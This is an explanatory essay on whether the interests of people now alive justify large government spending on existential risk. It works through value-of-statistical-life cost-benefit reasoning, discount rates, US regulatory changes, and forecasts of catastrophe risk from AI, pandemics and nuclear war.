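# Do the interests of people alive today justify large spending on existential risk?

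## The claim and the concepts it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilization. Philosophers who want more done about these risks usually point to the enormous number of people who might live in later centuries. A second argument counts only people who are already alive. In its simplest form, it multiplies the expected number of lives saved by the amount a government would spend to save one. About 330 million people live in the United States, so cutting the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, such as from 3% to 2%, saves 3.3 million of them in expectation. The US government routinely spends millions of dollars to save one life, and Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, puts the figure its agencies use at $10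 million or more. Even at $5 million per life, a one-point cut is worth $16.5 trillion, more than half of annual US economic output.

The 3.3 million is an expected number, calculated by multiplying the 330 million deaths extinction would cause by the change in their probability. Nobody could name those 3.3 million people, because either all 330 million would die in an extinction or none would. Officials already reason this way about road safety and air pollution, where a rule slightly lowers the risk for many people and nobody learns who would otherwise have died. Under this argument, the all-or-nothing nature of extinction makes no difference to the value of the deaths.

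### Which catastrophes, and whose interests

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. An event from which humanity eventually recovers, even after many millennia, does not qualify. They use the term global catastrophe for an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity later recovers. Ord's estimates for nuclear war show how much the probabilities of the two can differ. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%.

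The difference between a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone matters much less if only people alive today count than if their descendants count too. In a comparison adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, one war kills 99.9% of humanity and another kills everyone. For people alive today, the second war is worse by the deaths of the last 0.1%, some 8 million people. But it also rules out everyone who might have descended from those 8 million, and if these descendants count, nearly all of the second war's harm is harm the first would not have caused.

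The philosopher William MacAskill, speaking to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, defined longtermism as the view that shaping the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority" today. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. Many longtermists also hold what Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calls a "total" view, on which creating a person who will live fifty happy years is just as good as adding fifty happy years to the life of someone who already exists. On person-affecting views, an outcome is good or bad only through its effects on particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain.

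The strictest person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who exist now, is hard to accept. The forum post *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* points out that a government following it would invest far too little in ordinary projects, such as protecting the people who will live on a floodplain in 2042. But an economist can restrict a calculation to existing people without holding this view. Jones sets the value of future generations at zero in his baseline and observes that a positive value would only raise the sum worth spending. His baseline result is therefore a lower bound, at least for readers who expect future lives to be good on balance.

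Governments use cost-benefit analysis to compare the money value of a policy's benefits with its costs. For policies that save lives, analysts start from willingness to pay, the most that people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. From this they derive the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total that many people would pay for small reductions that together prevent one expected death. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required US agencies to analyse major regulations in this way, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave the results too little consideration. Shulman and Thornley emphasise this legal basis. Officials can accept their argument without adopting a new moral theory, because it applies a familiar method to an unfamiliar kind of risk.

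### The premise that drops out

Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* sets out the standard longtermist argument, which starts from two claims about the world. The first is that nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence have raised the risk of existential catastrophe to a worrying level, and the second is that society could significantly lower that risk. To conclude that doing so is an overriding moral priority, longtermists add a claim about people who do not yet exist. Shulman and Thornley break the best-known version of this claim into three parts: the expected future population is enormous, those future lives will be good in expectation, and, all else equal, a future with more good lives in it is better. If all three are true, the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, far greater than the deaths of everyone now alive.

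The argument from living people keeps both claims about the world but replaces the claim about an overwhelming loss with one about the deaths of people alive today. Lewis, writing when the world's population was 7.6 billion, remarked that most people would regard 7.6 billion premature deaths as a considerable harm, whatever they thought about potential people.

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for the substitution, both about democratic politics. Many citizens reject the longtermist premise, and a government that based policy on it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias gives a deliberately grotesque example in which killing half of humanity would lower the risk of extinction from climate change from 0.001%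 to 0.0001%. One kind of longtermist reasoning favours the killing. Counting only people alive today rules it out, because it would cause 4 billion certain deaths to prevent about 72,000 expected ones.

A case for large spending that counts only the 8 billion people alive today requires the risk to be substantial and reasonably cheap to reduce. If trillions of future people also count, a very small reduction in risk can justify very large spending. Holden Karnofsky acknowledges this dependence in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thinks risks from advanced AI would deserve attention on modest estimates of how many people they affect, because he takes them to be very large and very neglected. If they were very small, he would be less sure that anyone should work on them.

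### One formula, three conclusions

All the calculations in this literature share a skeleton:

benefit = lives at stake × value per life × reduction in risk

A project passes a cost-benefit test if its benefit exceeds its cost. The reduction in risk used to calculate the benefit has to be in percentage points. Writers in this field use "a 1% reduction" both for lowering the risk by one percentage point and for removing 1% of the existing risk. If the risk is 3%, removing 1% of it lowers it by 0.03 points, which is worth about a thirty-third as much as lowering it by a full point.

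A calculation that covers only people alive today overstates what they have to gain if it multiplies a hundred-year risk by the whole current population. A commenter on Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) pointed out that over a century, people now alive die and others replace them, while those who remain grow older and have fewer years to lose.

People draw three conclusions from this formula, often without separating them: that governments should spend more on existential risk than they do, that a society should spend a large share of its income on it, and that an altruist's next dollar does the most good there. Evidence for one conclusion may not support the others.

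The easiest claim to defend is that the government should spend more than it does now. This requires only one unfunded project whose benefit exceeds its cost at the value per life that the government already uses. Shulman and Thornley propose a package for the United States that they judge meets this test, at a cost of less than $400 billion over a decade. That is large compared with current budgets for preventing catastrophes, but only about 0.14% of American national income each year.

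To justify spending a large share of income on existential risk, one has to show that further spending would still reduce the risk after the cheap measures have been taken, and that people would prefer the extra safety to the consumption they give up for it. Jones first calculates the value of completely removing a 1% risk of death. At $10 million a life, this is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. This calculation alone does not justify large spending, because no one knows whether any budget could remove the whole risk. Jones therefore has to model how much spending reduces the risk, and in some of his scenarios, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the right amount to spend is nothing.

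Reducing existential risk has to meet a stricter test for an altruistic donor than for the US government, because charities abroad can save a life for a few thousand dollars, far less than the government would pay to save an American one. A newsletter from 80,000 Hours, quoted in the discussion under Lifland's post, gives a cost ceiling for each. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point passes the government's test at any cost below $16.5 trillion. It saves lives more cheaply than the top charities of GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, only if it costs less than $234 billion, about a seventieth as much, even when lives worldwide are counted. At $1 trillion, the cut would be an excellent bargain for the government, but the donor would do better to buy bednets against malaria.

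Lifland's main objection to using the government test in arguments about charity is that people who want to do as much good as they can should compare existential risk with the best opportunities anywhere in the world. This objection doesn't apply to the claim about governments. One participant in the same discussion agreed that the US government should spend more on reducing existential risk, if only to protect its own citizens, but thought it was probably wrong to tell donors who care only about the near term to give to that cause.

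### How the argument developed

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, used the value of a statistical life in 2004 to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. Jason Matheny made a similar argument in 2007. Shulman and Thornley cite his paper as a precedent but also warn against its method, which estimates cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then compares the result with ordinary government thresholds. They think a government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. Seth Baum argued in 2015 that the case for preventing catastrophes can be made without appealing to the far future.

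None of this settled how much reducing existential risk is worth on a person-affecting view. In April 2018 Lewis wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, that to his knowledge nobody had "crunched the numbers". He offered a first rough estimate.

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the government version to a wider audience in an October 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The notes to *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021) use a value of up to $4 million for an American life, which makes the death of all Americans a loss of $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction over the next century is about one in six, as Ord suggests, then a 1% relative reduction in that risk, or about 0.17 percentage points, is worth $2.2 trillion.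 Shulman expected intelligent spending to achieve this for far less, with benefits probably more than a thousand times the costs. Over a hundred years, however, many of the Americans counted would be people not yet born in 2021. The $2.2 trillion therefore measures what a government owes its citizens whenever disaster strikes, and overstates the stake of people alive in 2021. Shulman blamed politics for governments' failure to act already. Voters, for example, demand flood defences in the years after a flood but lose interest as the memory fades, though the danger has not changed.

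In 2022 the debate turned to persuasion. Neel Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, argued in February that people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism should leave out the moral philosophy. His argument in Nanda (2022), *Post 45*, rests on two claims about the risk of human extinction within his lifetime: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing it, and engineered or natural disease at least a 0.1% chance. His own best guess for AI was 10 to 20%. Nanda leans towards person-affecting views and does not really call himself a longtermist, but he found that this made almost no difference to what he should work on. He noted that people already insist that bridges and aeroplanes fail far less often than one time in a thousand, and that they need no theory of future generations to do so. He did not estimate how far work or money would lower the two risks, as Lifland complained.

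Two months later, Alexander (2022) put the case most bluntly. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, "might kill you and everyone you know". Alexander argued that people who grasp that don't need to debate the welfare of their descendants in the year 30,000. He did give an example in which the two outlooks differ. Suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and that the choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill 10 billion. Someone who counts only the living is indifferent, because each option is worth 100 million lives, while a longtermist prefers to prevent the war. Alexander thought such choices almost never arise in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 present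 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell-style charities. He supposed that $30 million spent on existential risk would probably buy much more than a one-in-a-million chance. Lifland answered that this was far from obvious. Their disagreement is entirely about how much such spending would reduce the risk, and neither had a firm estimate.

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill agreed that catastrophic risk matters enormously even to people who care only about the next twenty years, but he distrusted any campaign that promotes a means in place of the goal behind it. People who give up meat for their health may swap beef for chicken, which does nothing for the animals. Similarly, people who join the cause because they fear for their own lives may leave if AI progress slows, or may push for faster progress if they decide that AI's benefits to them are worth the risk.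 Yglesias sided with Alexander. He wrote that the contentious claim is that AI might well cause extinction within a few decades, and that anyone who believes this needs no further persuading that extinction would be worth preventing.

Shulman returned to the subject with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, where they based the case for government action on explicit assumptions about risks, costs and discounting. In the version of his paper published in *The Economics of Transformative AI* in 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the risk from AI can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no value. One percent of US GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, about seven times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

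## How governments put a money value on present lives

The value per life in the formula comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year and would pay up to $1,000 to remove it. If nobody acts, one of them will die on average. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million to prevent that expected death, so the group's VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes gives the same figure ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001).

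The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the economists Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) write that it is "emphatically not the value of a human life". Nobody in the example has said how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death, and few of the 10,000 could raise $10 million to avoid it.

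Economists estimate the rate at which people trade money for small risks of death in two ways. Wage studies compare workers whose jobs differ in danger but who are as similar as the data allow in education, experience and industry. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 a year more than comparable safe work, its workers are accepting risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death. Other studies look at what people pay for safer cars and bicycle helmets. Both methods work only if people know roughly what risks they run and have other options. In wage studies, a dangerous job may also pay more because it is dirty or exhausting.

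Stated-preference surveys ask people what they would pay for a described reduction in risk. They can cover risks that no job or product carries, but respondents don't actually have to pay. People also often name about the same sum whether a programme would save a few of something or many, a criticism the legal scholar David Dana discusses in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2011). This is a serious weakness in surveys about extinction, where the answer ought to depend heavily on whether a programme reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point or a full point.

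According to Hubbell and Krupnick, a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compared 277 studies from 49 countries on the money value of lives. Nearly all of this evidence concerns small risks to individuals, such as accidents at work, rather than the death of everyone at once.

### Current figures, and the lower prices health services use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $47 trillion to Americans, compared with $16.5 trillion at $5 million per statistical life.

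Britain's Department for Transport values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, about a fifth of the American figure. Officials in both countries use the same reasoning, so the choice of country alone can change the estimated value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of five.

Health services often put a price on a year of life instead. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), one year in full health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, long approved most treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000. At £30,000 per QALY, forty years in full health are worth £1.2 million before discounting. Spread over the same forty years, the American $14.2 million comes to $355,000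 a year, around nine times the British figure of £30,000.

Much of this gap arises because the VSL measures what people would give up for safety, while a QALY threshold reflects what a health service with a fixed budget can afford before a new treatment displaces better ones. A threshold also makes the value of saving a life depend on age, since someone with ten years left has a quarter as much to lose as someone with forty. An estimate of the harm of extinction that uses QALY thresholds will therefore be much lower than one that uses the VSL, even if both count the same people.

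### Discounting and the rules in force

Governments reduce the value of future benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At 7% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps 1 ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or 51%, of its value. At 3% it keeps 74%, and at 2% it keeps 82%. The differences widen with time. If a life is valued at $10 million, saving one fifty years from now counts for about $340,000 today at 7% and about $2.3 million at 3%. A programme against a threat expected this decade keeps at least half its value at any of these rates, but one that protects today's children in their old age may fail a cost-benefit test at 7% and pass easily at 2%.

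Governments derive their discount rates in different ways. American officials have taken observed market interest rates as a rough guide. Cordes (2026) explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that Britain's 3.5% rate is the sum of 1.5% for preferring benefits sooner and 2% for expected economic growth, because an extra pound is worth less to people who will be richer. Individuals can be far more impatient than any government. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, a rate at which a benefit ten years away keeps only 6% of its value. The review's estimates varied enormously with context.

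The White House's Office of Management and Budget gives general US guidance on cost-benefit analysis in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023 and set a default discount rate of 2%. According to Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, the Trump administration rescinded that revision in January 2025, so the 2003 version is in force again. Under the 2003 version, agencies use rates of 3% and 7%, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. Cordes thought 7% was too high but suspected that 2% was too low. He suggested a default of about 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives.

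Most of the agencies that valued lives before 2025 still do so, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a large exception on 12 January 2026, when it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its past practice often gave the public "false precision and confidence". Feldscher (2026) writes in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency will now consider only the costs to industry when it sets limits on air pollution.

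For decades, avoided deaths from these two pollutants had made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. The EPA estimated that its 2024 standard on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits that year.

The EPA's objection would apply more strongly to extinction, because nobody has evidence about it comparable to the decades of health studies linking fine particles to early death. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that when a benefit is uncertain, an agency should publish a range around the best estimate. Leaving the benefit out amounts to counting it as zero, while the costs stay in even though they are uncertain too. The EPA's analysis had six lines on cost uncertainty. Hubbell and Krupnick's reply only partly applies to catastrophes, because an analyst still needs a defensible range of probabilities to publish.

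Other agencies have kept the VSL. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026), published six weeks after the EPA's change, restores a single VSL for people of all ages. The commission gives consistency with the rest of the government as one reason. People who argue that the US government should treat extinction like other deadly risks can still point to established practice, though that practice is less uniform than it was in 2024.

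### Whose lives count

Under the 2003 circular, an analysis should focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States", and agencies report effects abroad separately. The main figure for an extinction risk would therefore count about 330 million of the 8 billion deaths.

Cordes proposes valuing benefits to foreigners by how much Americans would pay to protect them, which keeps the premise that benefits are whatever Americans are willing to pay for. He reads the research as showing that Americans would pay something, but probably less per dollar of benefit than they would pay to protect one another. Dana came to a similar view from internet surveys about climate change. He asked separate groups, each of roughly 65 to 85 people, to value the protection of lives and settlements in different parts of the world. He concluded that the official assumption that Americans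 place no value on preventing such losses abroad was untenable. His samples were small, and the payments were hypothetical.

Extinction would kill about 23 foreigners for every American. If Americans valued a foreign life at even 5% of an American one, foreign deaths would add more to the total than American deaths.

Valuing lives differently by age has caused more political trouble than doing so by nationality. In a 2003 analysis of air pollution, the EPA applied a lower value to people over 65, which caused such an outcry that agencies have avoided a "senior discount" ever since. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value for people under 18 to $26 million. It abandoned this in 2026 because the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and because the value of a person's life would have halved on their eighteenth birthday.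 Under a single VSL, the death of a ninety-year-old in a global catastrophe counts as much as the death of a child. Most people would probably find that odd if they thought about years of life lost, and calculating in QALYs avoids this equal weighting.

Willingness to pay is a difficult measure to use for poor countries because it depends on ability to pay. Many low- and middle-income countries have no VSL studies of their own, so analysts adapt estimates from elsewhere (Wijnen, Dahdah and Pkhikidze, 2025, *The value of a statistical life in the context of road safety*). They often scale the value by income. For a country with a tenth of American income per head, proportional scaling turns $14.2 million into $1.4 million. Many economists think willingness to pay falls faster than income at low incomes, which would make the value lower still. If a 1% fall in income lowers willingness to pay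 by 1.5% (an elasticity of 1.5), the value is about $450,000.

These numbers can help a poor country's government decide how much of its people's money to spend on road barriers, but they are a bad guide to how much the world loses when someone dies. Adding them up across countries would count one American's death as being as bad as ten or thirty deaths in the poorer country, only because the American has more money. A global calculation can avoid this by using one value for everyone, but it then no longer measures what people would pay.

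### From separate risks to a shared one

The VSL is estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year, but Jones applies it to removing a 1% risk. The resulting value of $100,000 is more than a year of American output per head, about $90,000. At the same rate, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million. This scaling has to fail at some point, because people can't pay more than they have.

People will pay more for larger reductions in risk, but the amount gradually falls short of proportional as the reductions grow. Someone who pays $1,000 for safety gives up the things they will miss least, such as a few restaurant meals or a newer phone. As the bill rises, they have to give up things that matter more to them.

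How soon this matters depends on people's resources. The table is for a person with a VSL of $10 million for small risks. It makes the textbook assumption that losing a tenth of one's spending is equally painful at every level of income. The most this person will pay to remove a risk p is W × (1 − e^(−p × $10 million ÷ W)), where W is their resources.

| Risk of death removed | $10 million × risk | Most they would pay from one year's income of $90,000 | Most they would pay from lifetime resources of $2.5 million |
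|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $990 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,500 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $98,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | just under $90,000 | $824,000 |

Multiplying the VSL by the reduction in risk gives nearly the right answer for a cut of a tenth of a percentage point, whether people pay over a lifetime or within a year. For a cut of a full point, the result is still close if they can pay over a lifetime, but far too high if they must pay within a year. This is where a shared risk differs from a private one. A person facing a large medical bill can borrow and repay the money over decades, but if a whole country wants to buy safety this year, the scientists and factories have to come largely out of this year's output, however much anyone borrows. Americans therefore could not, and would not, spend the full $47 trillion value of a one-point cut at once. Smaller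 proposals, such as Shulman and Thornley's package of less than $400 billion over a decade, are far below this limit.

The limit also matters when a society faces several catastrophes. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe that would be worth averting on its own. Suppose people would give up 30% of their consumption to be rid of any one of three threats, and removing each costs 25%. Each project is worth doing by itself. But paying for all three would take 58% of people's consumption, because it would leave them with 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. In a model like Martin and Pindyck's, if extra money is worth a quarter as much to people who are twice as rich, they would give up at most 56% to be rid of all three. Removing all three threats is then worse than removing none, and the best choice is to remove just one.

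These percentages are extreme, and the effect nearly disappears for projects costing a fraction of 1% of income. But because of this effect, an analyst cannot work out separately what people would pay to avoid engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI catastrophe, and then present the sum as a budget.

Much of the earlier economics of disasters treated them as losses of income. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an early paper from the same project, points out that a fall in consumption takes away only a little of each person's well-being, while death takes away everything from the people who die. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) then used the VSL to estimate that people would pay 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. The figure is that high partly because a pandemic may also cause an economic slump. Since most people survive even a severe pandemic,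 this result supports large spending without any appeal to extinction. But the estimate is for avoiding the pandemics altogether, which no known programme could guarantee.

The remaining difference between ordinary risks and extinction is that everyone dies together. Growiec and Prettner examine whether this should matter to an individual. In their model, a person faces a yearly chance *m* of dying alone and a yearly chance *M* of dying with everybody else. Someone who cares only about their own life values next year's consumption at (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) of this year's, because they must survive both dangers to enjoy it. Both risks lower that value in the same way, so a selfish person has no reason to pay more to avoid extinction than to avoid an equal risk of dying alone. On this assumption, values estimated from road accidents can be applied to extinction, apart from the limit on budgets.

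People who also care about their descendants have less reason to discount the future. In a family whose births replace its deaths, someone will be there to enjoy what an earlier member saved unless a disaster kills the children too, so *m* drops out of the calculation and only *M* remains. With *m* at 2% and *M* at 0.1%, the selfish person discounts the future at about 2.1% a year, and the family at 0.1%. Some of the family's extra concern about extinction is for children already alive, but a calculation restricted to existing people should exclude the part that is for descendants not yet born.

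Growiec and Prettner conclude that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they have less reason to put anything aside for later, including money for preventing extinction. They make an exception for a measure that people believe will work, because it lowers the risk that made them impatient.

The model doesn't include a choice of how much to spend on prevention, but its survival formulas can be used to calculate how much a successful measure would be worth. If *m* is 2%, halving *M* adds about 1.1 years to a selfish person's life expectancy when *M* is 0.1%, and about 6.6 years when *M* is 1%. A higher risk therefore makes an effective remedy more valuable to that person, but less valuable to the family. Halving a yearly risk of 0.1% adds a thousand years to the family's expected future, while halving a risk of 1% adds only a hundred. The paradox is therefore much stronger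 for people who count distant descendants than for those who count only themselves and others now living.

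## How large the risk is and how much of it money could remove

Humanity has never suffered a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people, so nobody can work out the risk by counting past cases. Estimates rest on judgement, informed by statistical extrapolation, trends in technology and near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Shulman and Thornley convert Ord's estimates for the next hundred years into the risk that one American faces in the next decade.

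### From a century's risk to a decade's

Ord estimates that over the next century, the existential risk is 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 5%. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. To convert this to a risk per decade, Shulman and Thornley assume that every decade carries the same risk, *x*. The chance of avoiding all three dangers for ten decades is then (1 − *x*)¹⁰, and setting this equal to 83% gives *x* = 1.85%.

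A global catastrophe, by definition, kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 of the 1.85% chance that it happens, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans now alive will die of something else during the decade, which lowers their average risk to about 1%. That is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a road accident over the same period.

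The nuclear figure assumes that any full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Shulman himself expects a lower toll, though still in the billions, and some researchers doubt that the smoke would have that effect. The 17% total doesn't depend much on this assumption. It would fall to 15% if only half of such wars killed 5 billion people, and to 13% if nuclear war were left out.

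AI matters more because it accounts for over half of the total risk. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which humanity permanently loses control of its fate but most people survive. Such a future might be terrible for people alive today, but it would not kill 5 billion of them. Shulman and Thornley's calculation treats it as though it would. Counting only half of Ord's figure for AI lowers the total to 12.5%. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics leaves out those that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. These are nearly as bad for people alive today as extinction.

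The weakest step is assuming a constant rate of risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and pathogens may lie more than a decade away, and that nuclear war may become likelier if new technology lets one side destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. They think better preparation in later decades partly offsets this. A constant rate is a reasonable first guess for nuclear war, since the weapons have existed for eighty years and a crisis could come in any of the next hundred. It describes AI badly because a machine that nobody has built yet poses almost no risk, and most of the danger may come within a few years of its being built. A constant rate instead spreads Ord's 10% evenly, at about 1.05% per decade until the 2120s.

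### What other forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They tried to persuade one another before giving their final figures. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than 5 billion deaths.

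*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One group, asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another group, asked about the same outcome within the next hundred years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

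The choice between median and mean changes the result about threefold. The median is the typical researcher's estimate. An official who had no idea which researcher to believe would give each estimate equal weight and use the mean, because a minority with very high estimates might be right and a cost-benefit analysis has to allow for that. But the mean depends heavily on respondents who typed a large number without much thought.

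The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. In the rapid case, the same experts put the risk from all causes at 15% by 2100.

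The table converts these forecasts to a common period with the constant-rate formula. The forecasts cover different events, so the last column gives only a rough comparison.

| Forecast | Event | Probability given | Risk per decade at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, from Ord | At least 5 billion deaths from AI, pathogens or nuclear war | 17% in 100 years | 1.85% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | A tenth of humanity dies, any cause | 20% by 2100 | 2.8% |
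| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies, any cause | 9% by 2100 | 1.2% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Extinction, any cause | 6% by 2100 | 0.8% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction, any cause | 1% by 2100 | 0.13% |
| Grace and colleagues, median | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% in 100 years | 0.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid progress | A tenth of humanity dies because of AI | 10% by 2100 | 1.4% |
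| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow progress | A tenth of humanity dies because of AI | 2% by 2100 | 0.3% |

Some people who build AI systems give far higher estimates. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a time frame. These people know the systems well, but they are the ones whose views made news, and an average of public statements would depend mostly on who chose to speak.

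Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first of the survey questions above. The middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same share of the human researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, and nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so their agreement adds little evidence about the size of the risk.

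Superforecasters have a better general record than domain experts, which is a reason for a government to believe their lower risk estimates, but they have done badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the two groups had said 2.3% and 8.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the following 18 months and again found that superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than the experts had.

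This weakens one reason for low estimates, the belief that powerful AI is a long way off, but it doesn't show that powerful AI would kill anyone. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

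### Why the date of powerful AI matters to people now living

Most forecasters expect the risk from AI to rise sharply around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Ord's 10% estimate was the product of a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it did.

Recent forecasts put AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

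Independent experts are more cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert probability of 80% that AGI arrives before 2100. If it arrives, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour, while Legg's word "minimal" suggests a less demanding standard.

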